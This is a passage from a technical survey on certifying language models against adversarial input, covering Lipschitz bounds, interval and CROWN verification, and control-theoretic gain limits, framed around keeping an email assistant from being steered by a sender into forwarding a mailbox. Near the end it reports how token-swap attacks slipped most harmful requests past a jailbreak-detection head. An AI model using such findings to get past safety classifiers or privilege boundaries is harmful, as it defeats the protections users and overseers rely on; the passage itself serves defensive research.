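x − η Σ_j a_j A y_j

where the *y_j* are the tokens in the context, *A* is a weight matrix and the *a_j* are attention weights. This is a step of gradient descent on a convex (bowl-shaped) function of *x*. Two points that take small enough steps down the same bowl never move apart, so the gain with respect to *x* is at most 1. "Small enough" means that η is at most 2/*M*², where *M* is the length of the longest *Ay_j*. The whole step then has length at most 2/*M*, so the larger the context vectors are, the less attention can do. With a token at 10 and *A* = 1, it can move *x* by no more than 0.2.

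This guarantee holds only while the context stays fixed. In the email assistant, the sender writes part of the context that comes before the position where the model makes its decision. For changes to the context, Furuya and colleagues prove that the gain is finite, but the constant depends on the range of the inputs and the depth of the network. They also prove that their architecture can approximate any single-output function that satisfies the same two limits on a bounded region. This is encouraging about what such a model could represent, but it doesn't establish that a function within those limits can model language well.

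### Training language models under an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues tested directly how much accuracy transformers, the attention-based networks behind language models, lose under a Lipschitz bound. They used a four-part method to train transformers with a bound that held throughout training.

- **Capped weights.** After every training step, the algorithm limits the gain of each weight matrix to a chosen maximum. One way is to divide the whole matrix by its largest singular value. Another shrinks only the large singular values, by replacing each value σ with σ − ασ³ and then adding back α times the cube of the result. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 becomes about 0.97, while one of 0.1 hardly changes. The Muon training algorithm suits this second method because its updates have a known maximum gain, so the cap can provably offset them.

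- **Averaged residual connections.** Adding each layer's result to its input can double the gain every time. With *N* layers, the new models instead compute (*N* − 1)/*N* times the input plus 1/*N* times the layer's result. If the layer has a gain of 1, so does the combination.

- **Smaller attention scores.** The models divide the dot products by *d* instead of √*d*. This gives attention a gain of 1 with respect to its queries, keys and values, as long as these stay within a standard size.

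- **No normalization.** They contain none of the usual normalization layers.

The method for computing the overall bound first limits how large the hidden states can become at each layer. It then uses those limits to bound the gain of each attention layer, and combines the layers in order.

This worked well at small scale. A model with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, had a proven gain below 2 and predicted 60% of the text correctly. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger standard model that may not have been carefully tuned. In a separate test on small photographs, two simple networks without attention were both about 45% accurate, but one had a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. The one with the lower bound stayed accurate under stronger attacks.

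The larger models had 145 million parameters and were trained on internet text. In the table, accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicted correctly, and the last column gives the largest entry in any hidden state over a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | Cap on each matrix | Bound on gain | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced bound | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
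| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Enforced bound, hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| Enforced bound, soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Enforced bound | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| Standard baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

Judged by its loss, the model with a gain of at most 10 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. Raising the cap increases the bound so much because larger matrices allow larger hidden states, which raise the bound on attention, and these increases multiply from layer to layer.

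Applying these bounds to the email example requires accounting for a different norm. Newhouse and colleagues divide the length of each token's change by √*d* to get its root-mean-square, then take the largest value over all tokens. In this norm, rewriting all 400 tokens counts no more than rewriting only the one that changes most, which is convenient when the sender controls the whole email. With two scores, the certified radius becomes margin / (2 · *L*).

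For a gain of 10 and the assistant's margin of 2.0, the radius is 0.1. The models' token embeddings have a root-mean-square of at most 1, so swapping two unrelated tokens typically produces a change of about 1.4. The certificate therefore doesn't cover a typical one-word change. No email of the same length can be more than 2 away from the reference, so a margin above 40 would cover every one of them. (Over a full vocabulary of 50,000 scores, the required margin would be about 6,300, because the whole change could fall on just two scores.)

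For the model that matches the baseline, the radius is 10⁻²⁶⁴. The smallest positive number that bfloat16, a common number format for language models, can store is about 10⁻⁴⁰, so in that format the certificate covers only the original email. Covering every email of the same length would require a margin of 4 × 10²⁶⁴.

The figure of 10²⁶⁴ is an upper bound on how much an attacker can amplify a change, and the true gain may be far smaller. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that it is, because the model's largest activation was only 160. That is weak evidence, since it concerns the size of hidden states on ordinary text, whereas an attack depends on how fast they change on hostile text. Searching for sensitive inputs can give a lower bound on the gain, but reducing the upper bound requires a tighter proof, which Newhouse and colleagues left to future work.

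Their largest model is about 14 times smaller than the largest LipNeXt classifier. In October 2026 Brau and colleagues still knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image models. They considered Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.

### Sensitivity over many reasoning steps

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The text of each step becomes input to the next, so a perturbation can pass through the same layers many times. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, describe this with a hidden state *h* that each step updates using the original input *x*. They assume that the update function *f* satisfies

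‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ‖h − h′‖ + C‖x − x′‖

with γ less than 1. If an attacker changes the input by a distance *r*, the hidden state after the first step can move by at most *C* · *r*. After the second step the limit is (1 + γ) · *C* · *r*, and over many steps it approaches *C* · *r* / (1 − γ).

The mathematics does not support either part of Wang and colleagues' conclusion that longer reasoning reduces the effect of a perturbation but can never remove it. The bound rises with every step, because each step uses the perturbed input again. It would fall only if the first step amplified the change by more than *C* / (1 − γ), but they assume that the step amplifies it by at most *C*. An upper bound above zero also does not prove that any effect remains.

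Their measurements support the first claim, at least for ordinary variations in prompts. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of exam-style questions, asking each question with between 11 and 29 different prompts, none of which was an attack. Answers generally became more consistent as the number of reasoning steps increased, but the improvement leveled off within 16 steps. Answers also varied more when the prompts were further apart (a correlation of 0.62) and when the input embeddings were longer (0.51). The correlation with the length of the hidden states was weaker (0.23).

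The condition that γ is below 1 is also an assumption. Wang and colleagues fitted their formula to the measured changes and got values from 0.014 to 0.896, but these values describe only the tested prompts and do not bound the effect of others. Their theoretical bound on γ for softmax attention grows with the lengths of the input and the hidden state. At lengths typical of their measurements, about 60 and 145, the bound stays below 1 only if the combined gain of the weight matrices and softmax is less than about 0.00006.

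In practice, reasoning also passes through discrete tokens. A tiny change in the scores can replace "yes" with "no", and later steps then start from different text. Brau and colleagues note that a classifier that changes its answer cannot have a finite gain, because its output jumps at the boundary. The same applies each time a model picks a token, so a bound for a whole chain of thought would need a margin at every token.

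### Lower limits on how far hidden states move

Von Strauss asked instead whether two different prompts, up to a fixed length, can produce the same hidden state at the final position. He proved that almost every setting of a model's weights gives each prompt its own hidden state, unless the architecture forces some pair of prompts to share one under every setting. Under idealized assumptions, training preserves this property.

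The proof doesn't give the size of the differences, so von Strauss measured them on a pool of 100,000 texts with Llama 3 and Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. No two texts shared a hidden state, even after he rounded the states to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 matching pairs in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, mostly in the deeper layers. He also divided the distance between hidden states by the number of tokens that differed, and recorded the value that 99% of sampled pairs exceeded. For a small GPT-2 model, this was about 0.2% of the average hidden-state length for each differing token. Two unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so this figure is an average over many edits and is weak evidence about the effect of changing one word.

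These are lower limits on movement, so they can't provide a certificate, which needs an upper limit. They still matter for a privilege boundary because, in exact arithmetic, almost any change to the email moves the final hidden state of such a model. Noninterference could therefore hold only for the model's decision.

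## Interval and linear bounds on every reachable activation

A model's most sensitive region determines its gain, even if no email comes near that region. Interval and linear methods instead start from one reference input and a set of permitted changes, then calculate limits for each activation in turn. Together these limits enclose the reachable set, so they bound the hidden state as well as the decision. For transformers, these methods have so far covered small models, short texts and mostly small changes.

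### Intervals by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂

a₁ = ReLU(z₁), a₂ = ReLU(z₂)

m = a₁ − a₂

Let *m* be the email assistant's margin, the score for "do not forward" minus the score for "forward". At the reference input (2, 1), the two units receive 3 and 1, so *m* is 2.0, as before. Suppose the attacker can change each input value by up to 0.75.

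Interval bound propagation replaces every number with an interval that is sure to contain it.

| Stage | Intervals |
|---|---|
| Inputs | x₁ from 1.25 to 2.75; x₂ from 0.25 to 1.75 |
| Before ReLU | z₁ from 1.5 to 4.5; z₂ from −0.5 to 2.5 |
| After ReLU | a₁ from 1.5 to 4.5; a₂ from 0 to 2.5 |
| Output | m from −1 to 4.5 |

The lowest z₂ combines the lowest x₁ with the highest x₂, and the lowest *m* combines the lowest a₁ with the highest a₂. These bounds allow *m* to be negative, so they give no certificate. If the attacker can change each input by at most *r*, the lower bound on *m* is 2 − 4*r*, so intervals certify every *r* below 0.5.

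For a layer with weight matrix *W* and fixed vector *b*, the rule is

lower′ = W⁺ · lower + W⁻ · upper + b

upper′ = W⁺ · upper + W⁻ · lower + b

where W⁺ keeps only the positive entries of *W* and W⁻ only the negative ones. This takes little more computation than running the network.

Bounds calculated around one input can show that a unit stays inactive, which a single gain cannot. At the reference input (1, 3), z₂ is −2, and the same changes keep it between −3.5 and −0.5. ReLU outputs 0 throughout that range, so the changes have no effect on that unit's output. But each new request or reference email needs a new calculation.

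### Keeping track of shared causes

The true minimum of *m* in the example is 0.5, so the decision is safe, although intervals cannot prove it. *m* could reach −1 only if z₁ were 1.5, which requires x₁ = 1.25, and z₂ were 2.5, which requires x₁ = 2.75. The intervals record the range of each unit but not that both units depend on x₁.

This error, known as the wrapping effect, can compound from layer to layer. It also arises in recurrent models. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) describe a recurrent model that shrinks every perturbation by 15% per step while its intervals widen by 20%. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced tighter bounds with intervals inside blocks of a network to measure the effect of depth. The final bounds changed by up to 5.6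 with two such blocks and by up to 792 with three.

CROWN, a widely used method, bounds each activation with straight lines instead. Since z₂ lies between −0.5 and 2.5, the graph of ReLU never rises above the line that joins its two endpoints:

a₂ ≤ (5/6)(z₂ + 0.5)

Substituting this into *m* and writing everything in terms of the inputs gives

m ≥ x₁/6 + 11x₂/6 − 5/12

Most of x₁ has now canceled. The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.25, at x₁ = 1.25 and x₂ = 0.25, so CROWN certifies the decision. The largest *r* it can certify is about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for intervals and a true limit of 1. In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution backward, layer by layer, until the bound depends only on the inputs.

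For the upper limit on *m*, CROWN needs a line below ReLU, and any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 works. In the example, a slope of 0 gives *m* ≤ 4.5, while a slope of 1 gives the exact limit, 3.5. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest limits.

Zonotopes keep the same information in another form. They write each quantity as a center plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1:

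x₁ = 2 + 0.75e₁, x₂ = 1 + 0.75e₂

z₁ = 3 + 0.75e₁ + 0.75e₂, z₂ = 1 + 0.75e₁ − 0.75e₂

When z₂ passes through ReLU, the method approximates the result with a line and adds a new unknown, e₃, to cover the error. The margin becomes 1.96 + 0.125e₁ + 1.375e₂ − 0.21e₃, whose minimum is again 0.25. Each uncertain unit adds an unknown, so deep networks need ways to merge unknowns. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, presents DeepZ, an early zonotope verifier that also accounts for rounding errors.

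Branch and bound can close the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. If z₂ is positive, *m* equals 2x₂, which is at least 0.5. If z₂ is negative, *m* equals x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.5. One split therefore gives the exact minimum, 0.5. The successor β-CROWN handles thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor. The combined program, α,β-CROWN, won the annual competition for neural-network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2024, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin.

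### What NP-completeness implies

A complete verifier always settles the question, given enough time: it either proves that the decision is stable or finds an input that changes it. Brau and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues with proving that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. If *x*, *y* and *z* are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), then

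1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)

is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. A network can combine many such clauses, so asking whether it can reach a certain output amounts to asking whether some assignment makes every clause true. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such puzzles without taking exponential time on some of them. For a verifier, the danger is the number of cases: 100 units that could each be on or off give up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰.

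This is the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Near a given input, many ReLU units never switch, and a verifier can often settle a large group of cases with one bound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained a complete proof for a large image classifier from the 2024 competition. Incomplete methods such as intervals and CROWN avoid the exponential search because they may return "unknown". An application could refuse to forward the mailbox whenever the result is "unknown". That would be safe, but it would also block legitimate requests if the bounds were loose.

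NP-completeness also doesn't make a network robust or fragile. A perfect verifier might simply find a working attack.

Memory can become the limiting factor before computing time does. In one test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, CROWN needed about 27 gigabytes for a network with a single, very wide hidden layer. Splitting the matrices across two processors halved the memory needed on each.

### Why attention is harder to verify

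The products inside attention, which leave its gain without a limit, are also hard to enclose, because both factors can change. To bound the product *qk* of a query entry and a key entry with a linear function, start from the fact that neither *q* − q_low nor *k* − k_low can be negative. Multiplying them out gives

qk ≥ k_low · q + q_low · k − q_low · k_low

If *q* and *k* both lie between −1 and 1, this becomes *qk* ≥ −*q* − *k* − 1. This bound is exact when either number is −1, but when both are 1 it gives −3, although the product is 1. Starting from the upper ends instead gives *qk* ≥ *q* + *k* − 1, which is exact when either number is 1 but gives −3 when both are −1, where the product is again 1.

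*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used the first kind of limit in what the researchers believed was the first verifier for transformers. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) blends the two kinds and uses an optimizer to set the mixture for each product.

Interval bounds also lose information at the softmax, because separate intervals ignore the fact that attention weights add up to one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in the intervals 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. The lower ends already add up to one, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the separate intervals would also allow the first two to tie at 0.5. Exact verification is possible for transformers that use sparsemax instead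 of softmax. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) does this with mixed-integer programming, a standard method for problems with on-off choices.

### Verified transformers, from 2020 to 2026

Shi and colleagues verified classifiers that judge whether a review is positive, with up to three layers and a simplified normalization step. They let one word's embedding move in any direction, in sentences of up to 32 words. On Yelp reviews, the average certified radius with one layer was 0.0003 for intervals and 0.48 for linear bounds. With three layers, it fell to 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.07. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement, and the nearest one that changed the three-layer model's answer was 1.09 away on average. They also certified changes to two words at once, in sentences of up to 16 words. They considered the pretrained model BERT too hard to verify tightly.

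Trying every word is exact and practical for one position, but two positions with a vocabulary of 50,000 would take 2.5 billion runs. Bounds become useful at this scale. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, a zonotope verifier that certified radii 28 times larger on average than the previous best method. DeepT also certified long sequences in which any word could be replaced by any of its synonyms, where enumeration would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer. Synonyms are still a small part of what an email's sender can write. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) extends verification to changes in the text's length for decoder-only transformers, the type behind most language models.

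The table shows how far later work has gone. In the last three rows every number in the input embeddings can change slightly.

| Work | Model | Text | Permitted change | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 2020 | 1–3 layers | up to 32 words | one word's embedding | about 25 s for narrower versions |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 1–6 layers | sentences | one word's embedding | 3 s to 16 min with optimization |
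| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | TinyBERT, 4 layers | sentences | one word's embedding | 3–5 min with optimization |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | BERT-tiny, 4.4 million parameters | 8 tokens | all embeddings | 0.7 s |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 8 tokens | all embeddings | about 22 s |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters, second attention layer only | 8 tokens | all embeddings | about 45 min |

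On six-layer models, Liu and colleagues used optimized bounds to certify radii up to 3.6 times as large as those from the 2020 method. They caution that a ball around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words, so a larger radius doesn't necessarily cover more texts.

Zhang and colleagues calculate once how GPT-2's leading scores respond to small input changes, instead of passing bounds through the model layer by layer. They keep the 128 strongest of 6,144 input directions and bound everything else with a remainder term. When each input number could change by up to 0.001, the method certified the next token for 92% of 50 inputs. At 0.002, it certified 40%. Changes of this size are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates do not cover replacing even one word.

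The GPT-2 result is also not a complete proof, because Zhang and colleagues estimate the remainder from sampled perturbations and double it as a safety margin. When they multiplied it by 1.5 instead, the method certified two predictions that an attack then changed. The remainder can be bounded provably, but in a four-layer toy model the provable bound was 75 to 2,000 times as large as the sampled estimate.

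For the first attention layer, the bounds need no sampling and the method can handle larger sets. Zhang and colleagues enclosed five paraphrases of a sentence in a single set up to 3,500 times as wide as the usual one. For one attention head in BERT-tiny, they could still prove which token received the most attention in 43% to 57% of cases. This result bounds an internal mechanism over a set that contains real sentences, but it covers only one layer of a very small model.

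Verifiers also exist for much larger models, but they analyze a model's possible outputs rather than the activations that adversarial input can produce. *BEAVER* (2025) verifies the output distributions of five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, covering every output whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. Such a result could limit the chance that the assistant forwards the mailbox after reading one particular email, but the bound would not apply if the sender wrote a different one.

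A set containing every 400-token email is easy to define by letting each coordinate at each position range from its smallest to its largest value in the embedding table. Getting a useful bound from such a wide set is difficult. LayerNorm gives one limit that holds for any text. Before the learned scaling, the entries of a hidden state sum to zero and their squares sum to at most *d*, so no entry can exceed √(*d* − 1), which is about 27.7 for GPT-2 with 768 entries. But if the final scores are dot products with this normalized vector, and the weight vectors for "forward" and "do not forward" differ by a vector of length 1, the limit allows a margin anywhere from about −27.7 to 27.7, which rules out neither decision.

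## Control theory: bounding energy gain over depth and sequence length

Interval and linear methods track every activation separately. Control engineers instead track the energy of a disturbance and prove that the system cannot amplify it beyond a fixed factor. This older method was developed for machines such as aircraft, where the effect of a gust of wind should die out over many steps instead of building up. Researchers apply it to neural networks by treating either the layers or the tokens as steps in time. It gives tight bounds for small recurrent models but has not yet given a useful bound for a large language model.

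### Energy gain and storage functions

Run a system twice from the same starting state, with inputs that differ by Δu_t at step *t* and outputs that differ by Δy_t. The system has an L2 gain of at most γ if

Σ_t |Δy_t|² ≤ γ² Σ_t |Δu_t|²

for every pair of input sequences, whatever their length. In words, the output energy is at most γ² times the input energy. This is the same gain as before, applied to a whole sequence. Control theorists call it the incremental gain, because it compares two runs. A limit on the size of the output in a single run would not be enough for a certificate.

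Nobody can check every sequence, but a property called dissipativity reduces the problem to a single step. It requires a storage function *V*, a number that is never negative and measures how much of the disturbance remains in the system's state. Suppose that at every step

V_t − V_{t−1} ≤ γ²|Δu_t|² − |Δy_t|²

Adding up these inequalities leaves the final value of *V* minus its initial value on the left side. The initial value is zero because both runs start in the same state, and the final value cannot be negative. The right side therefore cannot be negative either, which is the gain limit. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) uses this argument for recurrent networks, which read one input at a time and carry a hidden state forward.

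For example, take a memory cell that keeps half of its old value and adds the new input, x_t = 0.5x_{t−1} + u_t, with x_t as its output. If *V* is the squared difference between the two states, then

V_t − V_{t−1} = 4Δu_t² − Δx_t² − ½(Δx_{t−1} − 2Δu_t)²

The last term can only lower the total, so the gain is at most 2. A constant disturbance comes arbitrarily close to this limit. If every input shifts by 1, the state shifts by 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on toward 2.

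Finding a storage function is generally hard, but for linear systems the bounded real lemma turns the search into a matrix inequality. The smallest γ that satisfies the inequality is the exact gain (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025, *L2RU*).

### Layers as time steps

If each step is a layer, the storage function can measure a perturbation differently at each depth. This helps with the pair of layers that made the product bound so loose, where the first layer multiplies the two coordinates by 10 and 0.1 and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Let the stored energy of a perturbation (v₁, v₂) between the layers be 0.01v₁² + 100v₂². An input perturbation (x₁, x₂) then has energy x₁² + x₂² before the first layer, between the layers and after the second, so the gain is 1.

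Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks*, made an early attempt to bound a network this way. Lyapunov theory proves stability by finding an energy-like quantity that never grows. They treated each layer as a dynamical system with its own storage function and derived a limit on the ratio of perturbation energy in the last layer to that in the first:

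‖Δ_last‖² / ‖Δ_first‖² ≤ β / (2(ε − ρ − 1/(2β)))

Here ρ depends on the layers, and β and ε are positive constants. A related formula covers the hidden layers as well.

Rahnama and colleagues tested the limit on small networks with 2, 6 or 12 hidden layers that predicted quantities such as house prices and the wear of a ship's turbine. No attack exceeded the limit. On many datasets the worst attack stayed far below it, though on the turbine data with six hidden layers it came close. The attacker was very weak because it had to add the same number to every input, and they acknowledged that this gave the experiment little practical importance.

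The proof is also weaker than the tests suggest. Each layer has to satisfy a condition that sets a minimum, not a maximum, on how far its output moves, so a layer that multiplies its input by 1,000 satisfies it. In the final formula, ε can also be chosen almost freely, although the theorem behind it guarantees only that some positive ε exists. If ε were free, a large value would push the bound toward zero for any network.

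Later work made the approach more rigorous. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) finds an energy inequality for each layer and links the inequalities into one limit for the whole network. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) explicitly treats the layer number as time. For one classifier of handwritten digits, its most accurate method proved a gain of at most 13.6, and a search for sensitive inputs found a gain of 13.3. For another, the proven limit was 101, far above the 15 found by the search but well below the 343 given by multiplying the layers' gains. *LipKernel* (2024) applies the inequalities during training. It bounds each convolution together with the activation and pooling steps that follow it, which restricts the network less than forcing every linear layer to have a gain of 1.

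### Recurrent models with a built-in gain limit

When the steps are tokens, the question is how long a disturbance survives as the model reads on. A model is contracting if any two runs on the same input converge, even when they start from different states:

|x_t − x′_t| ≤ K αᵗ |x₀ − x′₀|

with α below 1. The memory cell above is contracting with *K* = 1 and α = 0.5, so a difference of 1 shrinks to less than 0.001 after ten tokens. If an attacker changes one token and the rest of the text stays the same, the effect fades at this rate.

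Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, built models that are contracting for any parameter values. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix *X*. The program derives the network's weights from XᵀX plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, a sum that is always positive definite (the property that keeps a storage function positive). A valid storage function therefore exists for any *X*, and a variant also enforces a chosen gain limit.

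They trained such models to predict vibrations in an F-16 fighter jet from the signal of a shaker attached to its wing. The table compares the guaranteed gain with the largest gain an attack found. Error is relative to the size of the measured signal.

| Guaranteed limit on gain | Largest gain found | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
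| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| none set | 91.0 | 16.2% |

Bounds on the gain can be tight, and the tightest is at most 14% above the true value. But the best bound proven for the language model that matched its baseline was 10²⁶⁴. Reducing the gain from 91 to 10 nearly doubled the error. Two ordinary recurrent networks trained on the same data amplified small perturbations by factors of 290 and 980.

These models had about 118,000 parameters and were slow to run because every step required solving an equation. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) replaced that equation with an ordinary deep network whose gain is at most 1. This made each step 14 to 46 times faster, and the new models could classify images by reading up to 1,024 pixels one at a time. The tested models were contracting but had no preset gain limit. Barbara and colleagues suggest that the deep network could resemble a transformer,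 but their example is LipsFormer, whose bound is in doubt.

Massai and colleagues instead enforce a gain limit on state-space models, a family of recurrent models that can process long sequences efficiently. Each layer applies a linear recurrence, then a nonlinear function at every position, and adds the result to its input. The product of the layers' bounds therefore grows as quickly as before, and the design divides the final output by that product. For fifty layers whose parts have a gain of 1, the divisor is 2⁵⁰. The division enforces the limit, but it also makes the margins tiny if the layers actually amplify much less than their bounds allow. Barbara and colleagues describe state-space models with such limits as "yet to be tested at scale".

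State-space models with bounded gain are mainly used to control machines. If a machine has a gain of at most γ̂ and its controller a gain of at most γ, the small-gain theorem guarantees that the feedback loop is stable when γγ̂ is below 1. A disturbance comes back smaller after each trip around the loop, so its total effect stays finite. *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (Zakwan, Massai and colleagues, 2026) presents state-space controllers designed for this purpose. Stability in this sense is a weaker goal than a privilege boundary, because it lets a machine wobble slightly before settling down, while a privilege boundary has failed if an assistant forwards the mailbox even once.

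### A certified safety classifier

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, applied these ideas to safety heads, small classifiers that flag harmful requests before a language model answers. The version with a proof is a linear recurrence

x_t = Ax_{t−1} + Bu_t

where *u_t* is the embedding of token *t*. The sign of a weighted sum of the final state and input decides whether the text is toxic.

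The attacker may change every number in every embedding by up to δ. Let ‖A‖ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of *A*, often written ‖A‖∞, and define ‖B‖ in the same way. Let *r_t* be the largest distance by which any entry of the state can move according to interval arithmetic. Each step multiplies the existing uncertainty by at most ‖A‖ and adds at most δ‖B‖:

r_t ≤ ‖A‖ r_{t−1} + δ‖B‖

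Starting from zero, this gives δ‖B‖ after one token, δ‖B‖(1 + ‖A‖) after two and δ‖B‖(1 + ‖A‖ + ‖A‖²) after three. If ‖A‖ is below 1, this geometric series never exceeds

δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖)

however long the text is. With ‖A‖ = 0.5 and ‖B‖ = 1, the limit is 2δ.

Thapliyal trained two such classifiers on 10,000 online comments, one with a penalty that brought ‖A‖ down to 0.999 and one without the penalty, which had ‖A‖ = 1.091. On held-out comments with δ = 0.0001, the penalty raised the certified share of correctly classified examples from 41% to 59%. At δ = 0.001, it raised the share from 0.3% to 26%.

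With ‖A‖ = 0.999, the limit is 1,000δ‖B‖, but the series reaches only about 6% of that in the 64 tokens the classifiers read. The improvement therefore comes mostly from slower growth. After 64 tokens, the series reaches 62δ‖B‖ for the classifier with the penalty and about 2,900δ‖B‖ for the one without it.

The certificates cover very small changes. A δ of 0.0001 is well below the average change to a word's embedding from a one-letter typo, and 0.001 reaches only the closest synonyms. This is partly because the margins are small. Correctly classified toxic comments had an average score of 0.14, with the boundary at zero.

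The proof covers only this toy classifier, whose state has eight numbers, and not the larger two-layer head that Thapliyal built to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The larger head caught 99.4% of harmful requests on one benchmark and 98.8% on another. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, caught 100% and 99.5% when applied to the average of each prompt's token embeddings. An attacker who could see only the larger head's scores and replaced one token at a time got 93% of plainly worded harmful requests past it within ten steps. An attacker with access to the weights succeeded every time.

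Logistic regression's decisions can be certified, contrary to Thapliyal's argument that the recurrent approach is still worthwhile because only its decisions can be. If no embedding entry changes by more than δ, no entry of their average does either, so the score of a linear classifier with weights *w* changes by at most δ Σ|w_i|. This limit is exact, holds for texts of any length and takes one line to compute.

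### Is a norm below 1 the exact threshold?

Thapliyal claims that ‖A‖ < 1 is the exact threshold between classifiers that can be certified and those that cannot, and that the intervals are exact. Two small matrices disprove both claims when *B* is the identity matrix.

For the matrix A = [0, 2; 0, 0], which has norm 2, the intervals stop growing after two tokens, although according to the paper they should at least double with every token. The half-widths of the two state entries are (δ, δ) after one token and (3δ, δ) from the second token on. The matrix moves the second entry into the first and then discards it, so no disturbance survives for more than two steps.

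Now take A = [0.5, 0.5; −0.5, 0.5], whose norm is exactly 1. At each step, both half-widths grow by δ, so after 400 tokens the intervals extend 400δ in each direction. But the matrix rotates every vector by 45 degrees and shrinks it by about 29%, so old disturbances die out. Adding the largest possible contribution of every token gives a true limit of

δ(1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ¼ + ¼ + …) = 4δ

for each entry. After 400 tokens, the intervals are therefore about 100 times too wide. The cause is again the wrapping effect, since both entries depend on the same earlier tokens.

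A norm below 1 is thus sufficient for a bounded reachable set, but not necessary. Massai and colleagues use the standard stability condition for a linear recurrence, that every eigenvalue of *A* has an absolute value below 1. The eigenvalues determine whether repeated multiplication by *A* makes vectors grow or shrink. Both eigenvalues are 0 for the first matrix and have absolute value 0.71 for the second. For a linear classifier, adding up each token's largest effect on the final score gives the exact range, so intervals aren't needed at every step.

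Thapliyal's measurements do not show a clear threshold either. One passage reports that the classifier with a norm of 1.091 had no certified examples left at 32 tokens. Another reports that 42% remained at 64 tokens and that the share then leveled off. If the intervals kept growing, the share would eventually fall to zero, but too few of the comments may have been long enough to show this.

These calculations don't carry over directly to Mamba, a widely used state-space language model, because Mamba computes *A* and *B* from each token. An attacker's token therefore affects how much of the existing state is kept as well as what is added to it. If a memory cell holds the value 100 and the new token lowers the share kept from 0.9 to 0.1, 10 remains instead of 90, before the token adds anything. Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous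 Gating*, give conditions under which the effect of such a model's starting state still decays exponentially, whatever sequence of matrices the text produces. They also turned a related energy condition into a training penalty for the Mamba part of a forecasting model. The penalty reduced violations of the condition by about 92% with almost no loss of accuracy, but it did not make forecasts more accurate when the input was disturbed. They stress that the penalty does not certify the complete network.

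### Longer texts carry more energy

An L2 gain limits output energy relative to input energy, but the sender of an email can increase the input energy simply by writing more. If each of *n* tokens changes by a distance of at most ε, the total energy can reach

nε²

which has no upper limit as *n* grows. In the email example, a gain of 1 and a margin of 2.0 gave a certified radius of 1.41, or an energy of 2. If every token moves by just 0.1, each contributes an energy of 0.01, and a 200-token email uses up the whole allowance. At 20,000 tokens the energy is 200, as much as 200 complete word swaps.

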